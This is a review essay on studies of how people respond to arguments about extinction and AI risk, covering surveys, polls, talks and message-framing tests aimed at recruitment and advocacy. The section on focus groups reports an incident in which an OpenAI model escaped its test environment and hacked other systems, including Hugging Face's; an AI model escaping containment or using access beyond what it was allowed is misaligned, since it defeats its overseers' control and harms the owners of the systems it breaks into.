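Longtermists also ask listeners to see extinction as far worse than a disaster with survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who held this view, compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and extinction from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent dying and extinction. The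 table gives the share who chose the second. The last column comes from 71 people who had named existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
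| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, but a short reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller disaster and not from extinction doubled the share who agreed with him in both countries. The zebra and sterility versions suggest that people answer the plain question differently because they think less about what is lost afterwards when a scenario involves more human deaths. The sterility result in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance. The happy future version had the biggest effect, but it stipulates a world without war, crime or sadness, which advocates cannot honestly promise.

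Schubert and colleagues suggest that seeing extinction as uniquely bad may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to preventing it. The last column fits that idea, but most of these participants came to the study through an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups, so they may have adopted the view after joining. Not everyone needs the view, since Nanda works on AI safety without relying on it.

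### Does extinction come first?

In the same paper, 183 Americans tended to say that reducing extinction risk deserved funding ahead of areas such as education and health care, with an average of 5.4 out of 7. But when Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. They also asked a different group of 185 Americans about extinction on its own, and 63 per cent agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. Agreeing that extinction should be a priority is evidently a poor guide to how people would rank it against other issues.

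People rank extinction low even though they think it possible. The median American in that group put the chance of it this century at 5 per cent, but said that it would have to reach 30 per cent to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues then tried to close this gap by asking half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to consider first a risk to a city of a million people, so that the larger scale of extinction would stand out. This cut the median threshold from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent but left priorities essentially unchanged. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour an ordinary issue such as health care) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

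Their other experiment comes closer to the argument that advocates make. Some of its 568 American participants took a 10- to 15-minute lesson in expected value, and the rest did not. The lesson taught people to multiply the likelihood of a disaster by its size, using examples such as a volcano that would probably not erupt but could kill thousands. Of those who took the lesson, 85 per cent solved at least two of three practice problems, but their priorities were almost the same as those of participants who did not take it (−0.69 with the lesson and −0.68 without). The lesson lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent, which weakens the expected-value case for preventing it.

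This is the best evidence so far that teaching outsiders the reasoning does not make them put existential risk first, but it has limits. The two experiments leaned in opposite directions on the same scale, so the averages depend on something other than firm beliefs. The interviews took place between 2022 and 2024, and opinions may have changed since. The most important limit is that the lesson, as the paper describes it, gave no estimate of how much risk a dollar or a year's work would remove.

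Even people who accept that existential risks matter may find such estimates hard to use. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied how people divide money among several existential risks in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. Humanity has to survive every risk, so the chances of survival multiply. Suppose one risk is 50 per cent and another 10 per cent. Cutting the first by five points raises the overall chance of survival by 4.5 points, but cutting the second by five points raises it by only 2.5. A forum discussion, *People do not allocate enough resources to risks*, quotes the paper's conclusion that people choose groceries fairly well by price per ounce but do worse when choosing interventions by risk reduction per dollar. Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete budgets instead, each labelled with the total risk it would remove.

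### From a gift to a job

None of these experiments shows people the cost per life saved for both existential-risk work and something like malaria nets, then records which they choose. None measures career choice, and no study found so far does either. This is the central gap in the evidence, and the donation studies only partly fill it.

Changing careers has higher stakes than donating. An argument that shifts $1 of a possible $10 windfall may not persuade someone to leave a profession she trained for. Personal preference also plays a different part. A donor who loves cancer research does not make her $100 go further by giving it there, but a researcher who loves it may do better work and stay longer. Following a preference can therefore be sensible for a job-seeker even when it would look like a mistake in a donor, and a career adviser should expect preferences to count for more.

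People may also doubt that they could do much themselves. Coleman and colleagues asked which groups could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. Governments scored 5.8 out of 7, companies 4.9, non-profit organisations 3.9 and typical citizens 3.0. A listener with those beliefs could accept the whole comparison and still conclude that the government should act.

The most hopeful result for recruiters is that people chose more effective options more often when they imagined choosing on behalf of others. Berman and colleagues asked 419 people in Britain to fund one of three medical departments, imagining themselves either as a donor or as the president of the research centre. Arthritis had the highest rating for helping patients, then heart disease, then cancer. The presidents' odds of choosing a higher-rated department were 2.2 times the donors'. In a further study, 227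 people judged a man who had funded either the best-rated or the worst-rated department. They rated his decision 0.7 points lower out of 7 for the worst department than for the best if he was a donor, and 1.8 points lower if he was the president.

Someone choosing her own next job is more like the donor, since most people would say the choice is hers. But an official who already spends aid money on others' behalf, as Richard did, is used to thinking like the president.

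## How do newcomers respond to arguments about existential risk?

People who ignore a cost-effectiveness figure when they give to charity might still respond to the danger itself. Several groups of researchers have presented arguments about existential risk to people who had heard little about it. Nearly all of them then measured belief. A few also asked about priorities or intentions, and one team measured behavior, but only whether participants signed up for a newsletter. None tracked whether participants changed careers.

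### What 938 students made of it

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, researchers surveyed New York University students about effective altruism and existential risk. They advertised it as a survey of student values, paid $20 for about 20 minutes, and kept 938 of the 1,045 responses after removing people who rushed or failed an attention check. Most of the students were new to the subject. About 41 per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 7.4 per cent could explain it clearly.

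The students read a one-page introduction to effective altruism, which included the claim that the best charities do hundreds of times as much good as typical ones and that the same is true of careers. No other study of newcomers came as close to presenting the cost-effectiveness comparison, although the page gave no figures for existential risk. A quarter of the students rated their agreement with the introduction 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

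The students then read a short text on existential risk, which included Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of catastrophe this century. Afterwards, 482 students (51.3 per cent) put the chance of human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more. About 230 of them (47.9 per cent) did not agree that reducing existential risk was one of the most important global problems, even though their estimate of total extinction risk was at least ten times Nanda's 1 per cent threshold for AI.

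Part of that gap may come from how the researchers measured it. The students had just read a figure of about 17 per cent, and their median answer was 15 per cent, so many may have repeated the number without believing it. The researchers also counted anyone who chose the midpoint of the scale as not agreeing, which groups undecided students with those who rejected the idea. But Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap among the general public, in America and elsewhere. Their median participant in China put the chance of extinction this century at 15 per cent, but thought it would have to reach 40 per cent for preventing extinction to become society's top priority.

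Students who more often chose the option with the higher expected value were no more likely to agree with effective altruism or with the case for existential risk. The researchers tested this with three choices, such as one between a policy that saves 1,000 lives for certain and one with a 50 per cent chance of saving 10,000. On average, students picked the option with the higher expected value in 1.4 of the three. Students who felt a strong duty to help distant strangers were somewhat more likely to accept the case for existential risk (a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with caring about effectiveness was weaker, at 0.17.

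AI did worst. Students read that some experts see uncontrolled AI as the biggest extinction risk, and rated the argument's plausibility at 3.9 out of 7, just below the midpoint. The researchers then asked which of seven ways to spend a career the students might consider if they had the skills. Reducing extreme poverty attracted the most interest and reducing risks from AI the least, even though the students had just read why AI might matter more. This result is probably more out of date than the others, since most of these students would never have used a capable chatbot in April 2022. Students of science and technology were more interested in AI work than the rest, which is encouraging for recruitment because they are also the ones who could do most of it.

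### From "I could imagine it" to a click

The same survey allows a comparison between what the students said they might do and what they did a few minutes later.

| What the students said or did | Number | Share of all 938 |
|---|---|---|
| Could imagine changing career to do the most good possible | about 400 | 42.9% |
| Said they wanted a newsletter about effective altruism | about 250 | 27.0% |
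| Clicked on the link to the website where they could sign up | 22 | 2.3% |
| Signed up, going by new subscribers with university addresses | at most 2 | 0.2% |

More than nine in ten of the students who said they wanted the newsletter did not click on the link. If so many people don't do something that takes a few seconds, we can infer very little about how many would change career from the 42.9 per cent who said they could imagine it. The researchers were just as sceptical about donations, and described it as completely implausible that 62.8 per cent could imagine giving a tenth of their income to effective charities.

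The last row probably understates the students' willingness to act. Some may have signed up with a private email address, and people at the end of a paid survey usually want to leave. Another 5.7 per cent clicked on the offer of a free book. The 80,000 Hours newsletter gained 17 subscribers with university addresses while the survey was running, which would be 1.8 per cent of the sample if they were all participants. So perhaps one or two in a hundred students took even the small step of subscribing to the newsletter.

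Newcomers' agreement with effective altruism was also a weak predictor of whether they could imagine changing careers. The correlation was 0.11 among students who didn't already know what effective altruism was, compared with 0.35 among those who did. The students who already knew about it may have included more people who were already thinking of acting on the ideas.

The researchers classed 8.8 per cent of the students as very sympathetic to effective altruism, most of whom had not known what it was. One reader of the results estimated what this could mean for recruitment. If 5 per cent of these sympathetic students would take major action, about 0.4 per cent of all students could become highly engaged, or about 400 graduates a year from the top 40 English-speaking universities. If fewer than 1 per cent would, the movement had already reached most of its likely recruits by 2022. The survey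 can't show which guess is closer.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a much larger project, gives another reason to treat belief and action separately. It reports two experiments in which AI chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people on various issues. The chatbots had large effects on behaviour, including a rise of 19.7 percentage points in the share who signed a real petition. But the researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Giving people information changed their attitudes, but there was no sign that it changed their actions. The experiments involved political causes and small acts, so the result may not apply to careers. If it does, an advocate could raise someone's estimate of the risk without making them more likely to change jobs, and a different appeal might get people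 to act without changing their estimates.

### Do the arguments change beliefs?

The New York students gave their estimates only after reading the text, so nobody knows what they would have said beforehand. Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, asked people both before and after. They published the results in September 2024. Chatbots were familiar by then, but AI systems did not reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad until about ten months later.

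Grace and Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate. The poll measured only beliefs, not later steps such as changing careers.

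In the main round, 20 per cent of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15 per cent (roughly 75) lowered it, and 65 per cent gave the same answer twice. The difference between the number who raised and lowered their estimates is small enough that it could be due to chance. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points from about 24 per cent. The way people entered their answers also seemed to affect the results. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, and those who chose from a set of ranges started with much lower estimates.

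One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. The average ratings for all eleven were between 2 and 3 out of 5.

One reader of the results suggested that the dummy is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and that people rated it as one. That probably accounts for much of its score, so the score doesn't show that the public can't tell an argument from noise. But it also means that a high rating for "compelling" isn't evidence that anyone has changed their mind about extinction. For example, one participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

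### When people hear the other side

In the first round of these polls, unlike the others, each argument came with counterarguments. The texts came from Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). One argument is that AI could give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic. The counterarguments are that human values may turn out to be reasonably similar, and that the same complaint applies to anything that gives people more power.

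With the replies included, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When Grace and Young removed the replies in later rounds, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Forty people is a small group, and nobody randomly assigned participants to see the replies or not, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes to recruit this way. A person thinking of leaving a career will look up the objections or hear them from a sceptical friend, and a change of mind that depends on not hearing them may not last.

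Evidence from a live audience suggests the opposite. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

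In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something about as bad, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The largest shifts were among people who had heard little about the subject.

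| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

An hour of discussion may well persuade outsiders more than a paragraph on a screen does, but these fifteen newcomers were unusual outsiders because they had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title. The audience as a whole arrived with an average estimate about twice that of the people in the AI Impacts polls. Some of that difference comes from the question, since Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded.

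The study had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the occasion. People who have just spent an hour with a likeable author may shift their answers towards his views, even in an anonymous survey. The author also co-wrote the study and has an interest in showing that his arguments persuade people. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate how persuaded the audience was.

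The pattern by familiarity is also unreliable because Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had already heard about the subject. Someone who learned a lot that evening might underestimate what they had known before, which would lead to the people whose views changed most being counted as newcomers.

The study measured the audience's beliefs and, more loosely, how much priority they gave the risk. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. The wording came from the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so agreeing did not mean putting AI first. The study did not measure whether the audience intended to act.

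### Articles and videos

Most people will never attend such a talk, but they may see a news item. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risk, has tested the effect of several. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, it showed 500 Americans and Dutch people an article or a video about AI risk. According to its *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

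The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items, and published the results in Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*. The average estimate rose after every item, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, which led John Sherman to change careers, produced the biggest rise in estimates. The researchers recorded the beliefs of its 50 readers straight afterwards but did not ask about their careers, so the study doesn't show how common Sherman's response is.

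The Observatory also reports that between 26 and 64 per cent of participants in the first study became more "aware", depending on the item they saw. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction before and after seeing the item, and the researchers counted anyone who added AI or moved it up the list. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because someone who has just watched a clip about AI killing everyone could easily write down "AI" without being convinced. Neither study had a control group or measured how long the effect lasted.

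The results also depend heavily on how researchers ask about change. In a pilot study from around early 2025, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans a three-minute explainer on AI risk and asked whether it had made them more concerned, and 79 said yes. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, but the bigger problem is that the question encourages people to say yes out of politeness. AI Impacts instead asked participants for an estimate twice, and two-thirds did not change theirs. However, people's estimates of a risk can differ from how much they worry about it. In a 2023 survey Wilson cites, 22 per cent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all.

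All of these results also depend on when people took part, because the public has been learning about the subject anyway. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three possible causes of extinction, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent a year later and 24 per cent in December 2025. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest figure, from 2026. Its author suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI systems explain the jump. The author also warns that the measure is rough and that the 34 per cent means little by itself, but each of these figures is higher than the one before.

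A newcomer in 2022 was usually meeting the idea for the first time, but a newcomer in 2026 may well have seen it on the news and formed a view. If the Harvard pattern is real, talks and articles will shift beliefs less as the idea becomes new to fewer people. More people will already believe in the danger before they hear from an advocate. Studies from 2022 and 2023 could therefore overstate how much an argument changes beliefs today and understate how many people would accept its conclusion.

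### Why some people say no

In 2023 researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement on extinction risk, and why. They sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could count under more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
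| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that other problems mattered more. Many people said that nuclear war or pandemics were more serious, partly because the statement mentions both. Many others brought up climate change, which it doesn't mention. Hardly anyone objected that the argument sounded like science fiction, though advocates often worry about this. People below the median age were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43 per cent compared with 28 per cent).

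A cost-effectiveness comparison at least addresses that objection. Someone who thinks climate change matters more than AI might reconsider after learning how few people work on AI safety and what one more person could achieve, though the experiments on priorities give little reason to expect this. The comparison would not help persuade people who think AI won't cause extinction.

The objection that AI is not yet dangerous may weaken as AI improves, even if advocates do nothing. In 2023 a person could look at a chatbot that got its sums wrong and reasonably see no threat. Many respondents thought this settled the matter, as if there were no need to work on a danger until it arrives, though few of them would say the same about floods. About 8 per cent of those who disagreed gave both this reason and the one about other priorities, so some of the people who rank AI low may be judging the AI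 of the day, and could change their ranking as it improves.

These are only the reasons people gave, and the researchers point out that respondents may not know why they disagree. Someone whose stated objection was resolved might also find another. People can also disagree with the statement without opposing all action. For example, a person can think AI is less dangerous than nuclear war and still want somebody to work on the risks from AI.

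## Which wording moves people most?

An advocate can open with effective altruism and its comparisons between causes, with longtermism, or with the danger itself, and the choice may affect whether a newcomer takes an interest. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 for opening with the danger. He thought that people who care mostly about the present and people who care about the distant future nearly always recommend the same work, so advocates gain little by first persuading strangers to accept the philosophy.

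Claire Zabel argued for the same change at greater length in 2023. She led the Open Philanthropy team that funded efforts to bring people into longtermist work, but she was giving her own opinion. Many of her colleagues had joined effective altruism because they cared about helping others and liked reasoning with numbers. They came to focus on AI and pandemics after they met arguments there about the far future and new technologies. They later recruited quite a few others the same way. Zabel worried about the people who lost interest along the way, such as those who find effective altruism too philosophical and may leave before they hear that AI could kill them.

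Zabel asked her readers to imagine waking up with no memory of how the movement had grown, and then learning that a catastrophe might be close. She thought they would tell people that they and their families might die because a small group was being reckless with technology, and that trying to prevent this was good and noble. They probably wouldn't recruit help by teaching moral philosophy. Zabel also thought this message had become much easier to believe than in 2012, because AI had visibly improved, more respected people were worried about it, and many institutions had handled COVID-19 badly.

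She also suspected that the movement liked its usual introduction for the wrong reasons. Existing members enjoy the company of the similar people it attracts, and those who rose through a talent for philosophy may be reluctant to hear that newcomers can skip it. She pointed out that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and animal welfare, and she expected that they could also contribute a lot to reducing existential risk. She proposed shifting a medium-sized share of recruiting effort for a few years and trying many different messages, while keeping the route through effective altruism open.

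The strongest counterargument Zabel could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had been drawn in by the danger alone. When she published the piece, about a year after writing it, she added that this had seemed more true in 2022 than in 2023. It is weak evidence, because recruiters had spent most of the previous decade talking about effective altruism, so people had had less chance to respond to the danger alone. Zabel had allowed for this, but she was still surprised by how many people doing valuable work had come in through effective altruism.

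### What recruits would miss

Neel Nanda argued that if the risk is high enough, longtermist philosophy is unnecessary. One effective altruist replied, with about 50 per cent confidence, that the danger might be enough to attract people but not to keep them. Suppose a biologist joins because she hears that the risk this century is above 10 per cent, and later research lowers the estimate to 1 per cent. She might reasonably leave, while a longtermist would still think 1 per cent far too high. This matters less if advanced AI is close, since a recruit would then need to stay convinced for only a few years.

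The same writer worried about open-mindedness. In the early 2010s effective altruists concentrated on global health charities. If they had recruited people by saying only that the best charities are extremely effective, the movement might have taken much longer to notice existential risk, because people who have learned only which cause currently comes first are less equipped to change their minds than people who have learned how to compare causes.

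That is a good argument about some recruits, but not all. A student who may spend years deciding where money should go needs to know how to compare causes, but a security engineer hired to protect an AI laboratory from theft can do the job without knowing that. One commenter suggested roughly this split, with a plain warning for mid-career people with relevant skills and the full sequence, from effective altruism through longtermism to existential risk, for students who might become deeply involved.

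People on both sides raised concerns about honesty. Zabel felt uneasy about introducing people to a broad movement for doing good while hoping they would end up working on one particular problem. William MacAskill, the philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* presented longtermism to the general public, was nervous about promoting anything other than what advocates fundamentally believe. If people campaign for a means to their goal, that means may later stop serving the goal.

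Both objections imply that advocates should give their real reasons, so the honest opening depends on who is speaking. Nanda is candid when he leads with the risk from AI. An advocate who would go back to malaria work if future generations didn't count would leave out her main reason by opening the same way.

MacAskill also doubted that opening with danger would attract more people. He thought plenty of people hated the idea of AI risk, and he cited early message tests in which longtermism and existential risk had done about equally well. Another reader thought that most of the best-scoring messages emphasised risk, but at that point both sides were relying mostly on hunches.

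### Which names do people like?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, later ran three pilot studies on the question. It has an interest in the answer because the movement it serves needs a name, but it has no obvious stake in which name does best.

In one study, about 1,200 British adults read the names and descriptions of several ideas and causes and rated how much they liked each, from 1 to 7. The last column below gives the share of people expected to rate AI safety above the item in that row.

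| Item | Average liking | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

The British public, at least, does not hate AI safety. Longtermism is clearly the least popular of the four, but its rating of 4.75 is still above the midpoint, so people liked it less than the other three rather than disliking it. Each person rated every item, which encourages comparison, so the gap might be smaller among people who saw only one.

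Another study split about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which saw either the name of each idea, its description, or both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description. Among people who saw only the names, "global catastrophic risk reduction" came just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". Longtermism did badly in all three groups, even the one that never saw its name, so a better name would not be enough. Part of the reason may be that people find it easier to like an effort to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, as the two risk-reduction fields were described, than a view about what matters, as longtermism was.

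The remaining study tested mild and provocative descriptions of the same causes on about 1,400 American adults. The provocative versions generally did worse. The gap was large for factory farming, where the mild version described reducing animals' suffering and the provocative one described ending the industry and campaigning against animal products. But people liked the pandemic cause about equally whether the description mentioned strengthening health systems or man-made diseases that could threaten the destruction of humanity. So mentioning the end of the world does not always put people off, though memories of COVID-19 may partly explain the pandemic result.

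These results only measure liking, which requires no commitment. The British study also asked which topic people would most like to learn more about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last again, but pandemic preparedness did relatively badly even though people liked it. So liking a cause did not reliably make people curious about it, let alone willing to work on it. The score for effective giving needs the same caution. It was described as using evidence to find where a donation has the greatest impact, which is close to the reasoning behind the cost-effectiveness argument. People liked that description, but many participants in the donation experiments still split their money.

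### Extinction against nearer harms

Campaigners who want new laws on AI have a different choice, between warning about extinction and warning about harms closer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

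The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but they did not ask anyone to do either. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often. This method ranks messages well because it forces people to choose between them, but it cannot show how persuasive any of them is. Someone who found all 18 compelling would still have to pick one as the least compelling in every set.

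Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could also lower its average a lot. Without one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, the mental health theme's score rose to zero. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but the detailed results place it fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, the age at which many people choose a career.

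Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. These explanations are plausible, and psychologists have studied all three in other contexts, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

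Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to reach the public about AI risks, one for the communications agency Blue State, and one for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They therefore tested a strategy they recommend, and it depends on messages about these nearer harms persuading people more than messages about extinction do.

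Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing they were to act after reading about various harms from AI. According to an advocate's summary, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the highest-scoring harm. If so, the 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act on extinction.

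By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is the strongest measure of behaviour in any of these framing studies, but the figure combines participants who read about different harms, so it does not show that reading about environmental harm produced more signatures than reading about extinction. According to the summary, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that were already happening or that threatened others they felt responsible for.

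These figures are second-hand and may be unreliable. The same advocate reports that the Seismic Foundation found public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who also draw on Seismic's polling, describe it as steady at around 60 per cent.

Social Change Lab has a stake in this research. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised recommendations that campaigners could use immediately and offered consulting to at least two advocacy organisations. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder had worked with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the group had already called anger the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement. The trial's findings, that environmental harm came top and anger predicted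 action, therefore matched the group's experience and existing beliefs. Random assignment and a plan registered in advance make it harder for such beliefs to shape the result, but an independent replication would be more reassuring.

Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The countries differ, but the rankings may also differ because the American test did not include environmental harm as a theme. Extinction ranked last in both tests, and that agreement is stronger evidence than either ranking alone.

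### What a real incident changed

People may rank extinction last because they find it too remote to think about, or because they don't believe it will happen. The most recent evidence favours the second explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the company held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they approve or disapprove, so researchers can see which passages work.

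The July script moved from present problems, such as data centres and harm to children, to catastrophic risks. It told people to take those risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August groups, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as scaremongering.

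That is a striking change, but the company altered other things at the same time. The August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious does not say how many people took part. It also does not say who paid for the work, though it labels one script "pro-safety" and the other "opposition", and presents a narrative for selling safety rules as its main finding. Focus groups can suggest why a message works, but they are too small to show how many people it would persuade.

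Still, the American message test and the British trial both predate the incident. If people dismissed extinction because nothing like it had ever happened, its last place in those rankings may already be out of date. Advocates could now talk more about what an AI system did in July and less about what a superintelligence might do.

Concrete stories also raise concern when they are invented or about a single person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised their concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The cost-effectiveness argument lacks this advantage because the 8 million people saved in expectation in the $375 calculation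 are all statistical victims. The experiment did not measure willingness to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of risk about jobs and children did better than emotionally vivid ones, a less encouraging result for storytelling. But their messages were only about a line long, too short for much of a story, so the two findings can both be right.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

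Some critics of the existential-risk movement also object to leading with extinction because they fear that people who worry about a future superintelligence will stop caring about the harm AI does today, such as biased hiring software. If so, even a successful recruiting message could reduce concern about present harms among people who hear it but don't sign up.

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the fear that such stories distract individual readers from immediate harms, but it doesn't show whether politicians or newspapers, with their limited time, neglect one problem when they take up the other.

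Campaigners who start with nearer harms are relying on concern about chatbots and jobs to spread to catastrophe, but the evidence for this is thinner than for concern spreading in the opposite direction. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such a campaign could get no further than symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots. They also found in their focus groups that people worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

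### A signature and a career

Wording that wins over voters may be useless for recruiting researchers, and vice versa. A campaign needs a very large number of people to do something small, while a research field needs a very small number to change careers. Suppose one message gets 300 in every 10,000 people to sign a petition but none to change jobs, while another gets 100 signatures and one new researcher. The first message is better for the campaign, and the second is better for recruitment.

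The published tests report averages, so they could not detect a message that appeals mainly to potential recruits, who are too rare to affect an average. The hopeful guess about the New York students was that about one in 250 might become highly engaged. Even if the general public were as promising as students at a selective university, a sample of 1,063 people would contain only about four such people. If all four had found extinction the most compelling of the 18 messages, it would still have come last.

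Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that early warnings of mortal danger moved the people now in AI safety to act, and conclude that these people are unusual. That is a reason not to rely on the warning to persuade voters, most of whom will not react as the insiders did. A recruiter could draw the opposite lesson, because she is looking for unusual people. But the insiders are the people who responded to the warning, so they are a poor guide to who else would.

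People's reasons for worrying about AI also matter more when they are researchers than when they are voters. A petition carries the same weight whether its signatories fear losing their jobs or fear human extinction. In the July focus groups, people supported all six proposed policies, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. But a researcher regularly has to choose which problem to work on, and her reasons guide those choices. If she joined the field because of lost jobs, she may sensibly study retraining schemes, which could be valuable but would do little to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

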